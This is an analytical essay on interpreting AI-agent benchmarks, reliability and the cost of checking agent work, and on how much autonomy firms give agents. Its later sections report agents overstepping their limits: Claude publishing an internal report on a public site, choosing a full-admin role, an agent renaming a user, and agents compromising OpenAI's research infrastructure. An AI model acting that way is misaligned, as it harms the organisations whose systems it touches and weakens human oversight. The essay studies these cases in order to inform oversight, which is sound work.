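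Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. The professionals who wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them based on the results. A low first score on such a test is weak evidence of what share of ordinary office work agents can do. Scores on some new benchmarks start high, though. Epoch AI reports a best score of 56% on MirrorCode, a benchmark launched in June 2026 in which models rebuild whole programs from scratch.

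### Training for the test

Another reply is that rising scores exaggerate the improvement. Once a benchmark is public, its tasks and answers can end up in the text that companies use to train new models. Companies can also deliberately train models on similar tasks. Such training accounted for most of a small model's rise from about 20% to more than 55% on CRMArena-Pro. That doesn't prove that the large AI companies target particular benchmarks, but they do train models heavily on coding and math, where a program can check the answer, and benchmarks tend to consist of the same kind of work for the same reason.

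If this explains much of the improvement, agents should do worse in real work than on benchmarks, and they do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, while a company's own staff know their code and might be up to ten times faster.

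The improvement seen on benchmarks also appears in real work, however. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company benefits from good results, but leaked benchmark tasks can't easily explain the rise. Benchmarks seem to greatly overstate what agents can do at any given time but correctly show that agents are improving.

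### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the best-known coding benchmarks, has models fix real problems in open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

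Faulty tests make every model look worse than it is, while leaked problems make newer models look better. The same benchmark could therefore mislead both critics who cite the failures and enthusiasts who cite the rising scores.

Other benchmarks have similar faults. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% when researchers graded it by hand. Princeton University then declared the benchmark solved. When experts worked through 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, Vidgen and colleagues found minor problems in 10% and corrected similar ones in the rest. To limit leaks, Agents' Last Exam keeps some tasks private and replaces some of the public ones about every six months, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. TheAgentCompany's tasks have been public since 2024 and some of its graders are too rigid, so its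 later scores might be too high or too low.

### What an average hides

The claim that agents are inconsistent can also remain true when average scores rise. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task. GPT-5.2 completed 23.0% of the tasks on an average attempt. It completed 40.0% at least once but only 11.0% all eight times, which is little more than a quarter of the tasks it could do.

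In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus accepts that Claude Mythos Preview was very good at coding compared with earlier models, but argues that the time horizon graph, which is based on 50% success, doesn't measure reliability at all.

METR's curve can show how much the success rate matters. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% and, according to Naam, 4 hours at 80%. If the first figure is exactly 16, β is 1, and the curve gives these horizons:

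| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation supports Marcus's point that a model can be impressive at a 50% success rate and still have limited use for someone who needs it to be right nearly every time.

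METR has found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete grows at a similar rate whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%, and it expects the same at higher success rates. An agent that is too unreliable for a job today may therefore be reliable enough in a year or two. Only a new test with repeated attempts, not an old score, can show whether it is.

### Which findings last longest

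Some findings go out of date faster than others because they depend more on the model tested. Exact figures depend on it most, and the table of first and latest scores shows how quickly most of them, including the 19% slowdown in METR's trial, went out of date.

Particular weaknesses can last longer, depending on their cause. Agents in TheAgentCompany got stuck on a pop-up because of their browser, and better tools could get around it. Giving in to false authority persisted across models, as Claudius did it in the newsroom with both Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5. Models as recent as GPT-5.5 still did worse over several messages. Neither of these last two weaknesses is certain to last, but a claim that a newer model has overcome them needs testing.

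Differences in how well agents do different kinds of work also seem fairly durable. In 2025, agents finished far more software tasks than finance tasks in TheAgentCompany. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The strong and weak areas may change, but an average is still a poor predictor of how agents will perform in any one area.

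Findings about measurement should last longest, since many of them concern people or research methods rather than a particular model. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and so did at least two people in its 2026 survey, so self-reports are still unreliable. It is less certain that the error is still the same size, because nobody has repeated the comparison between beliefs and recorded times with newer tools.

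Measurement methods also become less reliable as models are replaced, even if the lessons about them still hold. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index rated newer models far too highly, and METR's trial design stopped working within a year. Repeating an old test exactly therefore doesn't guarantee a comparable result.

### What a citation needs

Anyone who cites one of these results should name the model, the scaffold, the latest rerun and, where possible, the date of the test rather than of publication, which can come months later. A fair summary of TheAgentCompany would be that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 24% of 175 simulated office tasks in OpenHands in December 2024, and that GPT-5 finished 40% with a text-based browser in October 2025, after researchers had rewritten some of the tasks.

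Often a study has no recent rerun to cite. METR skips some releases and tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Princeton University has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 model's score on TheAgentCompany or on the multi-turn version of CRMArena-Pro. Anyone citing such an old result should say that it is old and that no newer one exists, so that readers don't mistake the lack of a rerun for a lack of progress.

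## What the results show about letting agents work unsupervised

Even a current score would not show whether a company can leave an agent unsupervised, because none of the studies that skeptics cite tested an agent with full permissions and no supervision in an ordinary firm. Such an agent could spend money, change records and write to customers, and nobody would look at its work until something went wrong.

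### What each study left out

The table compares the five studies and Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna.

| Study | Who does the work | Human comparison | Repeated runs | Adversarial users | Real money | Who approves actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Agent | None | None reported | No | No | Nobody |
| CRMArena-Pro | Agent | None | None reported | Yes, people asking for secrets | No | Nobody, but the agent can only read records |
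| METR's 2025 trial | Developer with AI tools | The same developers without AI | No | No | Only the developers' pay | The developer |
| Project Vend | Agent, with staff for physical work | None | No | Yes | Yes | Staff handle purchases; the agent sets prices alone |
| Remote Labor Index | Agent | A professional's finished work | None reported | No | No | Nobody during the work; judges assess the result |
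| Andon Market | Agent, with two employees | None | No | None reported | Yes | The agent decides most things, including hiring |

In the three benchmarks, agents acted without human approval, but their mistakes could not hurt anyone. For example, researchers could reset TheAgentCompany's simulated office, but a real firm cannot reset its systems that way after an agent deletes its files.

Andon Market comes closest to the missing test, since Luna had a company card and hired its own staff. But it is a single shop, owned by a company whose business is studying agents.

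### Why a completion rate is not enough

A completion rate doesn't measure how long an agent's work takes to check or how much harm an unnoticed failure does. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and checking the agent's result takes 10. The person checks every result and redoes the task whenever the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time per task in minutes is:

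10 + (1 − p) × 60

If a task takes a person 60 minutes, and the person spends 10 minutes checking an agent's attempt and redoes the task when it fails, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time brings the average to 52 minutes (10 + 0.7 × 60). It saves eight minutes per task even though it usually fails. The break-even success rate is about 17% (10/60). If checking took 20 minutes, the same agent would add two minutes per task.

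If nobody checks the work and an undetected failure takes ten times as long to deal with as the task itself, the expected time is (1 − p) × 600 minutes. A wrong invoice might take that long, because someone has to find the error, correct it and apologize to the customer. The agent then saves time only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, since the task takes a person 60 minutes. At a 90% success rate, adding a check cuts the expected time from 60 minutes to 16. Skipping the check saves time only when the success rate is above about 98%.

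These results assume that instructing and running the agent costs nothing, that a failed attempt is useless but does no damage if someone catches it, and that the check catches every failure. The table shows what happens if the check instead misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs 600 minutes:

| Agent's success rate | Perfect check | Check that catches 90% of failures | No check |
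|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52 minutes | 90 minutes | 420 minutes |
| 60% | 34 minutes | 56 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 90% | 16 minutes | 21 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 99% | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |

With the imperfect check, the 30% agent makes things worse, while the 90% agent still saves a lot of time because it produces few failures for the check to miss. The table also assumes that the company cannot tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail, although repeated runs can sometimes show this.

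*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, analyzed a similar arrangement, in which a professional tries the model, reviews the result and does the work alone if it isn't good enough. It concluded that this could save time and money. The tasks took professionals seven hours on average, and comparing the finished work took a grader over an hour. Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. If checking takes one hour, the expected time per task, including any redone work, is 4.7 hours instead of seven. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, which would lower the expected time to 2.8 hours.

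These savings are probably overestimated. The graders could compare the model's work with a professional's, but someone checking new work has nothing to compare it with. Two human graders also agreed only 71% of the time.

### How well people check

People often approve actions they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of the requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

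The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Anthropic was also making auto mode the default for many customers and had an interest in showing that it worked. But the company's usage data also suggest that people approve many requests out of habit. Users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, yet they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may pay more attention when making a few larger decisions than when approving one command after another.

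Independent evidence also shows that people often fail to catch an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 they saw that went beyond what the agent should have done (40%). In an initial sample of 94 people, rules written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approvals did.

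Refusing a dangerous command is a different skill from finding a mistake in a finished report, so these rates do not belong in the table above. But they suggest that a company should test its reviewers as well as its agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives one reason why reviewers may differ. It found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent, but also on how much time they have and how tired they are.

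### How much freedom companies give agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 27 steps per task in TheAgentCompany without human help. Researchers may count steps differently, but agents in the benchmark seem to have had more freedom than most companies gave theirs.

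Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. It does each task by itself but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

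The teams told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately limited their agents to make them reliable. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them, and others suggested actions for an expert to approve. Despite these limits, several teams said their agents finished work about ten times as fast as people, even when the agents took minutes to respond.

The data come from April to November 2025, and many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also looked for agents that had reached real users, so the study can't show how many others failed before reaching users.

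Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage records from the company's products in late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work before Claude stopped or a user interrupted it was about 45 seconds. In January 2026, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn.

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. So they seem to have partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. But they may also have interrupted more because they gave Claude harder work.

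Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Human involvement was also less common on complex tasks, where it might matter more. It appeared in 67% of actions on those tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

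Surveys of managers give a less consistent picture:

- Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval.
- EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) found that 41% of organizations let agents make or approve important business decisions. About one in five let them start financial transactions.
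- In a November 2026 survey by the research and news company PYMNTS, 89% of large US companies used agents, but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently.

These surveys used different questions, and the one from Help Net Security covered other kinds of AI, such as predictive analytics. They also measured what managers believe or would allow, which may differ from what the software does. EY's finding that 99% of organizations had an agent problem or near miss is also hard to interpret, because it includes errors that someone stopped in time and the survey did not measure severity.

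Still, some companies give agents a lot of authority. Nobody has published how often those agents succeed, so the surveys show that managers are willing to take the risk, but not that the results justify it. But according to polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

### Longer work with less help

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do several days of research nearly unsupervised. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. Members of the original research teams then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

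The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem they met. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators, who study AI, had underestimated the agents, expecting them to get stuck on technical errors.

Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

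Kirgis and colleagues did intervene a few times, to fix a fault in the scaffold, give the agents an extra day and ask them to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. They also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with similar results. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, before it had run large enough experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as they acknowledge. The original teams had spent months, and nobody tested what a person could do in six days. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would not have helped the agents, which is plausible given how much of the budget they left unspent.

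The test shows why the effort needed to check an agent's work matters. A failed program usually produces an error message, but a poor research paper can look complete, and in this test only experts on the paper's specific question could tell that it was poor. The ten-minute check in the illustration is unrealistic for such work.

Agents do better when people can steer them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on tasks its researchers had given to agents over the preceding six months. Among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier produced this figure, and OpenAI did not say what the interventions were. Some may have been one-line corrections, and the agent might have succeeded without them. But the figure leaves out failed tasks, so the share of all such tasks that agents finished without help must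 be less than half of their success rate.

### Failing at a task and exceeding permission

A low completion rate shows that an agent often fails to finish its tasks, for example because it can't close a pop-up. It is weak evidence of how often the agent exceeds its permissions, such as by deleting the wrong database, which even a capable agent might do.

Anthropic gives two examples from its own offices. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. When someone wanted read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions, but both would have passed a simple test of whether the report was online or the billing data were accessible.

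Agents sometimes exceed their permissions because they are unable to do a task properly. One agent in TheAgentCompany, for example, renamed a user because it could not find the right colleague. But a more capable agent could do more damage with permissions it should not have. Better models may therefore finish their tasks and still be unsafe to trust with a company's passwords.

Capable agents exceeded their authorized scope more than once in 2026, and OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system in July after agents compromised its research infrastructure. These incidents weaken the claim that agents cannot do much, but they support caution about the permissions agents are given.

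It is unclear how common the problem is in ordinary companies. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, 49.8% of whom had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorized action by an agent in the past year. That figure combines suspected and confirmed cases, and Salt Security, the company behind the survey, has an interest in such findings. Only 17.5% of respondents said they could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly.

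### The case for the skeptics

Even if agents are useful, skeptics can argue that nobody has shown one doing ordinary work reliably without supervision, though AI companies have every reason to publish such a result. In most of the benchmarks, agents had clear instructions and nobody tried to trick them, but they still failed often. On longer work, OpenAI's own figures show that people stepped in on most of the tasks that succeeded.

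The damage mistakes can do strengthens this argument. In the illustration, an agent has to succeed about 98% of the time before it makes sense to stop checking its work, and that threshold rises if an undetected failure does more damage. The newest agents fall well short of this on many kinds of office work. Human approval also offers little protection if people approve most of the dangerous commands. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed knew their agents better than any outside critic, and most chose to give them little autonomy.

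The case against letting agents work unsupervised is weaker where failures are easy to see or do little harm. A coding agent can run its program's tests, and a bad draft of an internal memo is a minor problem. The case also relies partly on data from 2025, and companies may have loosened their limits on agents since then.

### The case for their opponents

Defenders of agents can reply that working unsupervised is the wrong standard, because companies check the work of new employees too. Even an agent that usually fails can save time if checking its work is quick and reliable. Agents' scores have also risen since the studies came out.

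Supporters of more autonomy can argue that people use agents more cautiously than they need to, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest stretches of independent work also grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were learning to trust models they already had. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and greater trust does not prove that the trust was warranted.

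Automated checks can also supervise agents. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used auto mode for safer work. But together with the experiment on dangerous commands, this is reasonable evidence that an automated check can be better than approval by a tired person.

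*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends relaxing oversight requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, with closer oversight of actions that are risky or hard to undo. For example, a company could let an agent draft refunds at first, then issue small ones, and later larger ones, as long as its record stays good.

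The skeptics' opponents are convincing about supervised work, but their best evidence does not cover agents with full permissions. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on.
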